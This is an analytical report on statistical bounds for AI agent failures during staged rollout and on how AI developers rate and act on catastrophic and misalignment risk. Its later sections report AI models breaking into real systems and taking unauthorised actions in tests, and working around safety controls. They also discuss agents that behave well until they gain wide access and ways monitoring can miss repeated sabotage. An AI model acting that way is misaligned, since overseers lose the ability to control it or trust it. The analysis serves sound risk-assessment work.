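An agent with a serious failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 has about a 93% chance of at least one such failure in 27,000 customer tasks. Even an agent that fails a tenth as often has a 24% chance. The developer should therefore expect a failure during the rollout and decide in advance how to respond. Otherwise, people who have just promised customers a release date will make that decision.

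One choice is to count the failure and continue with a lower cap. If it happens in the fourth stage, the agent has one failure in about 9,500 tasks, which puts the upper bound at 1 in 2,000. The next stage could then have 2,000 tasks instead of about 3,170. Another choice is to repair the fault and start again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that this is less cautious than keeping the whole record and assuming that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes their result. In one example, an assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 clean tasks to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be clean. A single failure roughly doubles the total, to 9,229.

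The stopping rule also needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. They show that logs which record only that the monitor failed, and not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A safe outcome after the car brakes also doesn't show that braking was necessary. The agent's developer would have the same difficulty with every command that a safeguard blocked.

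### Using a few prior beliefs

The plan above does not use anything the engineers knew before the test. A full Bayesian analysis would, but it needs a complete prior, which is hard to justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a compromise in which the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior least favourable to the claim among those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose the engineers are 75% confident that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and will say nothing more. Many priors fit this belief. The least favourable one puts 75% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 25% just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, because an agent that barely misses the limit is the hardest to tell from one that meets it. After n clean tasks, the probability that the agent meets its limit is at least

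0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

The engineers' confidence is 80% after 3,000 clean tasks and reaches 95% after about 20,500, compared with 30,000 for the ordinary confidence bound. If they were only 50% confident at the start, they would need about 32,700. Bishop and colleagues report a larger saving for self-driving cars. It takes 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than a limit of one death per 100 million miles needs only 69 million.

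The method is much stricter than a flat prior when the stated beliefs are weak. In one version of the example with 46 future tasks, Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that the flat prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates. The number of clean tasks needed rose from 4,602 to 46,861. One failure then raised the total by only 12%, to 52,320. With other choices of ranges, no number of clean tasks is enough after a failure, because the stated beliefs remain consistent with a failure rate slightly too high for the claim.

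### When clean operation lowers confidence

The calculation above assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a method that allows for doubt about this assumption. The table applies that method to the agent, with the same 75% belief as before. The last column adds a 5% chance that outcomes are positively correlated, meaning that successes tend to follow successes and failures to follow failures.

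| Clean tasks | Confidence that the agent meets its limit, if tasks are independent | With a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 80% | 79% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

With the doubt, confidence peaks at about 90% after 36,000 clean tasks and then falls towards zero. It never reaches 95%.

This happens because the agent that the engineers described would be unlikely to produce such a long clean record. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. A test that can't reveal failures would produce a clean record almost every time. For example, the tasks might all be too easy, or the checking program might miss what goes wrong.

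Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall using smooth priors, again with a 5% doubt. These priors allow any failure rate, including rates below 1 in 100,000, which the least favourable prior rules out. Confidence at first stayed close to the usual Bayesian answer, and stayed close longest when the assessor started out most confident.

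Confidence doesn't fall if the software may have no faults, as engineers can sometimes argue for a simple reactor protection system. If the 75% belief were that the agent never fails, clean tasks would raise confidence until it levelled off at about 94%, but nobody could seriously claim that an AI agent might never fail.

A few failures can also help, because perfectly correlated outcomes would be all successes or all failures, and a mixed record rules that out. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then rise towards certainty, though the developer needs many more clean tasks for each failure. Confidence stays at zero if the assessor's initial doubts about correlation were too strong.

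It would be a mistake for the agent's developer to respond to a very long clean record by just letting it grow. The developer could test the pessimistic explanation directly by planting known failures or having people recheck a sample of results.

### Checking the bound after every stage

Repeatedly recalculating the bound during a staged rollout is harmless if any failure ends the rollout, because full release then requires 30,000 tasks without a failure. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would meet that requirement only 5% of the time.

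It is risky for the developer to keep testing after failures and release the agent as soon as the bound meets the limit. Under the ordinary formula, an agent exactly at the limit would pass about 11% of the time if the developer allowed up to three failures. If the developer could keep testing forever, the bound would be certain to drop below the limit eventually.

Some statistical bounds stay valid however often someone looks at them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* explains them through an imaginary gambler. In the agent's case, the gambler starts with one unit and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher. Each clean task multiplies the money by 1 + λ/10,000, and each failure multiplies it by about 1 − λ, where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money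 on average, and the chance that the gambler *ever* has 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Once the money reaches 20 units, the developer can reject the claim at 95% confidence.

The table compares the number of tasks needed with λ at one half.

| Failures | Test of fixed length | Checking at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 59,900 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 73,800 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 101,500 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 129,200 |

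With λ at 1, a run with no failures would again need only about 30,000 tasks, but a single failure would wipe out almost all the money. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* averages over bets of many sizes so the tester doesn't have to guess the best size.

### Failures of a kind not yet seen

Suppose the agent deletes a customer's records and the developer adds a confirmation step that prevents a repeat. The developer now needs to know how likely the agent is to fail in a way that no existing fix covers. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* puts an upper bound on this probability by letting the gambler lose money only when a new kind of failure appears. If the agent and its tasks stay the same, the probability can't rise as testing continues, because each kind of failure counts as new only once.

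The method was tested on real coding sessions whose failures an AI judge had sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, the next session had about a 15% chance of containing a new kind of failure. Showing that this chance had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. When a cheaper program did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 fully checked sessions, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943 because the bound had to allow for the program's labelling mistakes.

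If an agent has never failed seriously, any serious failure would be of a new kind, so a bound on new kinds of failure can't yet improve on the ordinary bound. The bound on new kinds becomes useful once the developer has seen and fixed some failures.

Colombi and colleagues instead bound the rate of the most common kind of failure that hasn't appeared yet. If the developer lists 100 kinds in advance, a simple version of the bound after n tasks is ln(100/0.05)/n. After 3,000 tasks, each kind still missing has a rate below about 1 in 395. Even if 60 kinds have already appeared, the developer has to use 100 in the formula, because the 40 missing kinds were identified from the test results. Colombi and colleagues derive tighter bounds that adjust for this. Such bounds can rule out a single common hazard, but the 40 missing kinds could each be rare and still add up to a large risk.

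### What survives a model update

If the developer replaces the model inside the agent, the 3,000 clean tasks were run with the old version. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied how much of such a record remains useful after a change. They replayed logged tasks to find the first step at which the changed agent would act differently. If there is no such step, the logged result still holds. If the change would have stopped the agent there, the log shows what harm the agent had already done, provided the log records when the harm happened. If the agent would have carried on differently, the log can't show what would have happened next.

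A replacement model reproduced none of 99 logged tasks, while the old model, given the same inputs and random seeds, reproduced all of them. The new model's developer therefore could not have drawn conclusions about it from the old log and would have had to run the tasks again from the start.

Smaller changes gave more informative bounds. Zhao and colleagues considered two versions of a filter that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. They decided in advance to approve a version if its 95% bounds put harm at no more than 25% of tasks and success at no less than 37%. Using a log of 7,200 tasks run without a filter, they bounded harm between 24.4% and 34.5% for one version and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the other. Both ranges include the 25% limit, so both results were undecided.

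They then restored the agent's saved state at each refused command and ran only what came after. This gave estimated harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% in live runs, and led to the same decisions, to reject the first version and approve the second. This method used about half as many calls to the agent as a live test would. These harm rates are more than a thousand times the limit in this report's example, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for rare failures.

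The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the change in advance. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the filter in its instructions, the agent gave up on more tasks than predicted from the log.

A developer can also argue that the new situation is no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that moves to less demanding conditions. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raised it to 89.9%, where it levelled off because more old evidence couldn't remove the doubt about whether the two situations were comparable. That doubt should be larger for a new model, since a model that is better on average can still be worse at the rare tasks that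 matter.

The safest choice is therefore to return an updated agent to a small cap. But if the rollout takes four months and the developer updates the model every two months, no version will finish it. The developer would have to update less often, find failures faster, or rely on safeguards that stay the same from one model to the next.

### Failures that staging can't contain

The main objection to staged deployment is that it works for frequent, fixable failures but not for a single irreversible one. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10 million chance per task of destroying every customer's records along with the backups. The chance of seeing this failure during the rollout's 27,000 tasks would be 0.3%. After full release, at 200,000 tasks a day, it would happen about once every 50 days, and a stopping rule would take effect only after the records were gone.

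The objection is correct, and more data of the same kind wouldn't answer it. As *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* acknowledges, no method based on sampling can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage. Restrictions suit this problem better because they limit the damage from one failure, whatever its probability. For example, the developer could keep backups where the agent can't reach them and directly test restoring a customer's records from them. Staging could then handle a failure that would otherwise be irreversible.

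Behaviour can also change with scale. While an agent has few customers, attackers have little reason to study it and its copies seldom affect one another. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent took over a workspace from another. Cases where both agents broke the rules were four times as common as they would have been if the violations were independent. A developer can catch some of these effects by increasing one thing at a time, such as the number of agents that share a workspace, and requiring new evidence for each increase.

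A staged rollout wouldn't catch an agent that behaves well only until it has wide access. Such an agent would pass every stage with the same clean record as a safe agent. To find it, the developer would need a different kind of test, such as a simulation in which the agent appears to have wide access already.

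## How AI developers report bounds and act on them

An agent that behaves well only until it has wide access would be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Some AI companies now publish ratings of the risk that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe, and of other catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. They can't get these ratings by counting catastrophes, so they argue from tests, safeguards and experience with earlier models. The result is still a bound, usually in words, and four questions help to judge it:

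- Does the company give a range?
- Does it explain where the uncertainty comes from?
- Did it decide beforehand what it would do with the result?
- Did the uncertainty change what it did?

### Anthropic's ratings of misalignment

The table shows five of Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models.

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
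| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The first comes from Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company published as practice for later reports. The next two come from its February 2026 *Risk Report* and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic raised the rating in its August 2026 *Risk Report* and repeated it in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards.

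Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these labels, and the April rating shows that the risk can rise without a change of label. Readers therefore can't tell whether the August change means the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

#### How Anthropic divides the risk

In the August report, risk means the total harm Anthropic expects from misaligned models after allowing for its safeguards. The report covers eight pathways to harm, such as a model secretly weakening safety research, planting backdoors in code or copying itself out of the company's computers. It distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would show up across a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it needs conditions so narrow that tests could miss them.

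The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the formula for each kind, which is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Anthropic adds up the three products. The table gives its claims about them.

| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
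|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

To cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic also claims that its list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The division lets readers see where the case is weakest. Anthropic is only fairly hopeful about stopping pervasive misalignment if it exists, so the rating relies heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely. Verbal ratings such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can't be multiplied, and the factors aren't independent. Several of them depend on the claim that Anthropic's models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges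 that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that its models lack covert capabilities. If it is right, pervasive misalignment has a probability of 1% and safeguards miss 30% of the harm. If it is wrong, the probability is 10% and safeguards miss 90%. Averaging each factor across the two cases and then multiplying gives 0.7% of the harm that misalignment would cause if it were certain and there were no safeguards. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives the correct figure, about 1.2%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the case where Anthropic is wrong.

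According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic expects monitoring to catch a misaligned model because the model would have to plan or attempt serious harm many times. Repeated attempts make detection less likely than expected if the monitor's misses are correlated. A monitor that detects 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of detecting at least one of ten if its misses are independent. If the ten attempts are so alike that the monitor detects either all of them or none, the chance stays at 30%. Mowshowitz also doubts that the first signs would stand out from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

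He also objects that the total risk can't be "very low" if one part of it, the risk from engineered misalignment, is "low". Anthropic may not intend the labels for the parts and the total to share a scale, but readers can't check.

#### Why the rating rose

Anthropic attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In three cases, Claude models broke into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. In a fourth, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

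According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that it raised the rating because it had become less certain, although its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Senior staff argued for and against the decision.

The Next Web describes this as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence, but the incidents are evidence about Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. Mowshowitz points out that the company discovered the break-ins only after similar events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests. That should lower confidence in the company's monitoring, even if it shows nothing about the models' long-term aims.

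Raising a rating because of uncertainty alone can also make sense. Suppose Anthropic's risk estimate is lognormal and its median stays the same, but its 95th percentile rises from 3 times the median to 30 times. The mean then rises nearly sevenfold. Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, so a wider range should raise its rating unless the median falls.

Separate ratings for risk and evidence make clear whether the estimate of a risk changed or the uncertainty around it grew, which a single label can't do. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The same format would have suited misalignment risk in August, perhaps as "very low risk, weaker evidence than before".

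#### What the change altered

The higher rating had little visible effect. Eighteen days after publishing the report, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, whose system card repeated the "low" rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, but told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

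It also changed its security and training practices in August and presented the changes as a response to the incidents. The incidents would have justified these changes under either rating.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework behind the reports, commits the company to describing its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall level of misalignment risk, but doesn't make any action depend on whether that level is "very low" or "low". In February, Anthropic had already concluded that the benefits of its work outweighed its risks, which it considered low enough, so the new rating didn't require further action.

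On the four questions, Anthropic explained its uncertainty well, but it gave no range and had no decision rule. The uncertainty changed the label more than it changed any decision. The company could have adopted a fairly modest rule, such as a promise that a higher rating would suspend its models' access to the most sensitive internal systems until an outside reviewer had checked the monitoring.

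### Acting as if a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic handles uncertainty about chemical and biological weapons differently. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic writes in the September system card that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold, so it "conservatively treated" earlier models as having this ability and did the same for the new one. Filters screen conversations in real time, customers need approval for exemptions, and security controls protect the model from theft.

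The test results show why Anthropic was unsure. It had set levels of performance in advance that it would consider notable:

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.22, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

The first two results suggest that the model may be past the threshold. The third doesn't, but Anthropic increasingly doubts that this test measures anything useful. None of the tests measures how much more likely an attack becomes, and repeating them wouldn't provide that measurement. Anthropic instead acts as if the model is past the threshold.

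Anthropic goes further with CB-2, the threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold, but applied expanded safeguards anyway. Biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 on a scale where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert, and none gave it a 4. An exercise in defending crops against an engineered disease was less reassuring, because graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of three teams of generalists from those of two teams of specialists when all five teams had the model's help.

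Precaution is easier with biological risks than with misalignment because the safeguards already exist and mainly affect people who ask about dangerous biology. Such safeguards can still block harmless requests, as Anthropic admits happens with its filters for cybersecurity, where it also chose a wider safety margin.

Anthropic doesn't apply the same default to every unclear result. In a test of how well models can run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the score, but a developer still has to decide how to act until it has a better test.

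#### From Claude Opus 4 to the current policy

Anthropic first applied precautionary safeguards of this kind in May 2025. Its policy at the time required it to show that a new model was below a threshold or else act as if the model had crossed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model needed them, but this was the first model for which it couldn't clearly rule that out.

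The Opus 4 system card describes an experiment that contributed to this decision. People wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. The group with the model scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. The groups' averages, 63% and 25%, each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the internet-only group's true average had been 22%, the ratio would have been 2.9, which is above 2.8. A company that compared only the point estimate with its limit would have ignored this uncertainty and judged the risk acceptable.

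The experiment does well on all four questions. Anthropic set its limits in advance, published the margins, and added safeguards because the result was too close to show clearly whether the limits had been crossed.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed that approach. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any existing safeguards. GovAI at first reacted badly to this, then came to value the new risk reports, though these reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about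 itself.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, replaces "rule it out or act" with a standard for the arguments developers should make about risk. For CB-1, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its products won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misalignment, the argument can be simple and rely on the model's limited abilities while the risk is "merely plausible", but it needs more support as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The burden of proof stays on developers. Anthropic expects to meet these industry-wide recommendations but doesn't guarantee it. For CB-1, it firmly commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced for Opus 4.

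The new standard suits a risk that depends on safeguards as well as the model's abilities, because a developer can meet it without knowing exactly what the model can do. It is also harder to enforce, since people who agree that a developer hasn't ruled something out can still disagree about whether its argument is strong.

#### Moving the limit

Anthropic also rewrote the CB-2 threshold between its two risk reports. According to The Next Web, it used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic writes that its models may give significant help but don't meet the new definition. The agent's developer could do something similar by raising its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 900 after the clean run, which would let the agent pass without a tighter bound.

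Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, since they wrote the first ones before they understood the threats well. Mowshowitz accepts this but thinks the bar for changing one should be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross the old line. He now takes the frameworks that set these thresholds "seriously" but not "literally". He expects companies to adjust a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. A company could make its changes easier to judge by reporting results against both the old and new thresholds for a year.

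### Rules at other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have written rules for results that suggest danger without proving it. The table compares 2025 versions of these rules with Anthropic's.

| Framework | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The company can't show that a model is below the threshold | Acts as if the model has crossed it |
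| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company lacks a strong argument that the risk is low | Keeps existing safeguards, and aims to meet the industry standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A score reaches an indicator that the company set in advance | An internal group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper tests |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A score reaches an alert threshold, set below the critical level | Prepares a response before the critical level arrives |
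| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | A model crosses a "yellow line" | Strengthens safeguards and controls the release |

OpenAI's rule leaves more to judgement than Anthropic's did, but the two have led to similar decisions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) reports that, as a precaution, the company treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

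Google DeepMind allows for uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below the critical level, which lets a developer act on an inconclusive result before it becomes urgent. The gap has to cover errors in the test and any progress before the next one. If the upper bound is typically five times the estimate, and ability doubles between tests, the alert threshold should be no higher than a tenth of the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

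The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses a yellow line for early warnings and a red line for risks it considers intolerable. In its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it found that none of the leading models it tested had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line. The laboratory didn't control most of these models, so it could only call for more detailed study. A "cannot rule out" finding changes a decision only if someone with authority over the model has agreed to act on it.

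### When a lower bound is enough

In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The range of plausible capabilities included the critical threshold, and OpenAI acted on the upper end of that range. It later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". OpenAI's 2025 framework reserves this rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards for these models during development as well as before release.

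The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses, so the models had to do original security research. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

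Readers can draw a conclusion from this without a precise success rate. Even three successes in three runs would put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at only 37%, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run, so an attacker could afford to try again after a failure.

The test conditions matter more than the sample size. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is a lower bound on what the models can do under those conditions. It doesn't show that they could defeat an alert security team, or that a customer could get them to try. To argue that the "Critical" rating was wrong, someone would have to show that the models succeeded mainly because of the extra access, rather than that the sample was small.

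Once a company accepts a rating that its model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, it still has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. For that, it needs an upper bound on how often attackers get past them.

### What outside reviewers can check

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considered the claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was "very low" in February 2026. METR didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion. It would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone, but thought that events since the model's release supported it (METR, 2026).

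Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rates the risk that Opus 4.6 would secretly undermine its users or developer as "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with this rating, partly because the public had been using the model for some weeks without a major incident.

Such a record is weak evidence about catastrophes themselves. If it covers five weeks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 31 catastrophes a year. The record is more informative if smaller incidents usually come first. If a model inclined to sabotage would cause 1,000 noticeable incidents for every catastrophe, five weeks without any such incident would put the rate of catastrophes below about 3% a year. But this reasoning fails if the model can hide its smaller acts of sabotage or is waiting for a better opportunity, so it depends on the same claim about covert capabilities as Anthropic's own case.

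Evidence from public use can confirm a rating after a model's release, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model. A company that wants to rely on such evidence should limit use in the first weeks, as in a staged deployment.

Reviewers' access varies. For the February review, Anthropic gave METR some unpublished material. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its contents, but not whether it leaves something out.

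The reviewer with the widest access was one of Anthropic's own Claude models, Mythos 5, which could search the company's internal messages, documents and code for anything that the draft misrepresented or omitted. After 24 minutes, it wrote that the section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them. They are useful, but as Mythos 5 pointed out, a Claude model is a poor judge of whether Claude models are trustworthy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the report but hasn't done so.

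#### A pathway that the February report missed

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons weren't running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February report left the platforms out, which made its rating for known chemical and biological weapons wrong. Anthropic has since changed that rating from "very low" to "low".

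It then searched the old conversations with another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This bound is fairly loose by the methods of earlier sections. With a clean sample of 30 from the 378 flagged exercises, up to 34 of the 378 could still have concerned the staff, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also wrote that a dangerous person could probably have got a job on these exercises, so misuse would have been easiest to hide there. Reading the other 348 would have shown how many of the flagged conversations were concerning. Planting known dangerous examples would show how many Sonnet 5 tends to miss.

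Anthropic sensibly concluded from the discovery that other problems of this kind were more likely. No range calculated from the filters' test results would have included this failure, because the filters were switched off.

### Would numerical limits help?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scores highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The main criticism is that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or judge whether it has kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without inventing new methods.

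Some critics want AI companies to state limits on risk as numbers, as regulators do for aircraft. The usual reply is that a figure such as 1 in 100,000 a year would be falsely precise, because nobody can calculate the probability that a model will help to cause a pandemic. Anthropic makes the related point in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

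This reply is stronger against numerical estimates than against numerical limits. A company chooses its limit, so the limit can be too high or too low, but it can't be imprecise in the way a measurement can. If a company set a limit of 1 in 100,000 and could only put the risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, it could honestly report that it didn't know whether the risk was below the limit. Calling the risk "very low" can hide that uncertainty. The reply does show that a company with a numerical limit might be tempted to produce an estimate that falls below it. That is a good reason to require a range and an outside review.

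Companies can also put numbers on the parts of a risk they can count. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This is an upper limit, but readers need the number of monitored responses to interpret it. Across 10 million responses, for example, it would allow almost 1,000 cases. Readers also need to know what share of such cases the monitoring catches.

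Anthropic already has one numerical threshold for a catastrophic risk. Its policy requires the strictest measures if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, meaning that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and efficiency would normally improve ninefold together in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold to meet this threshold. In August, the company estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If its estimate were 1.6 times as fast, with a range of 1.2 to 1.8, Anthropic would be below the threshold. If the range were 1.2 to 2.2, it would be unclear whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, because the policy doesn't specify which end of the range counts.
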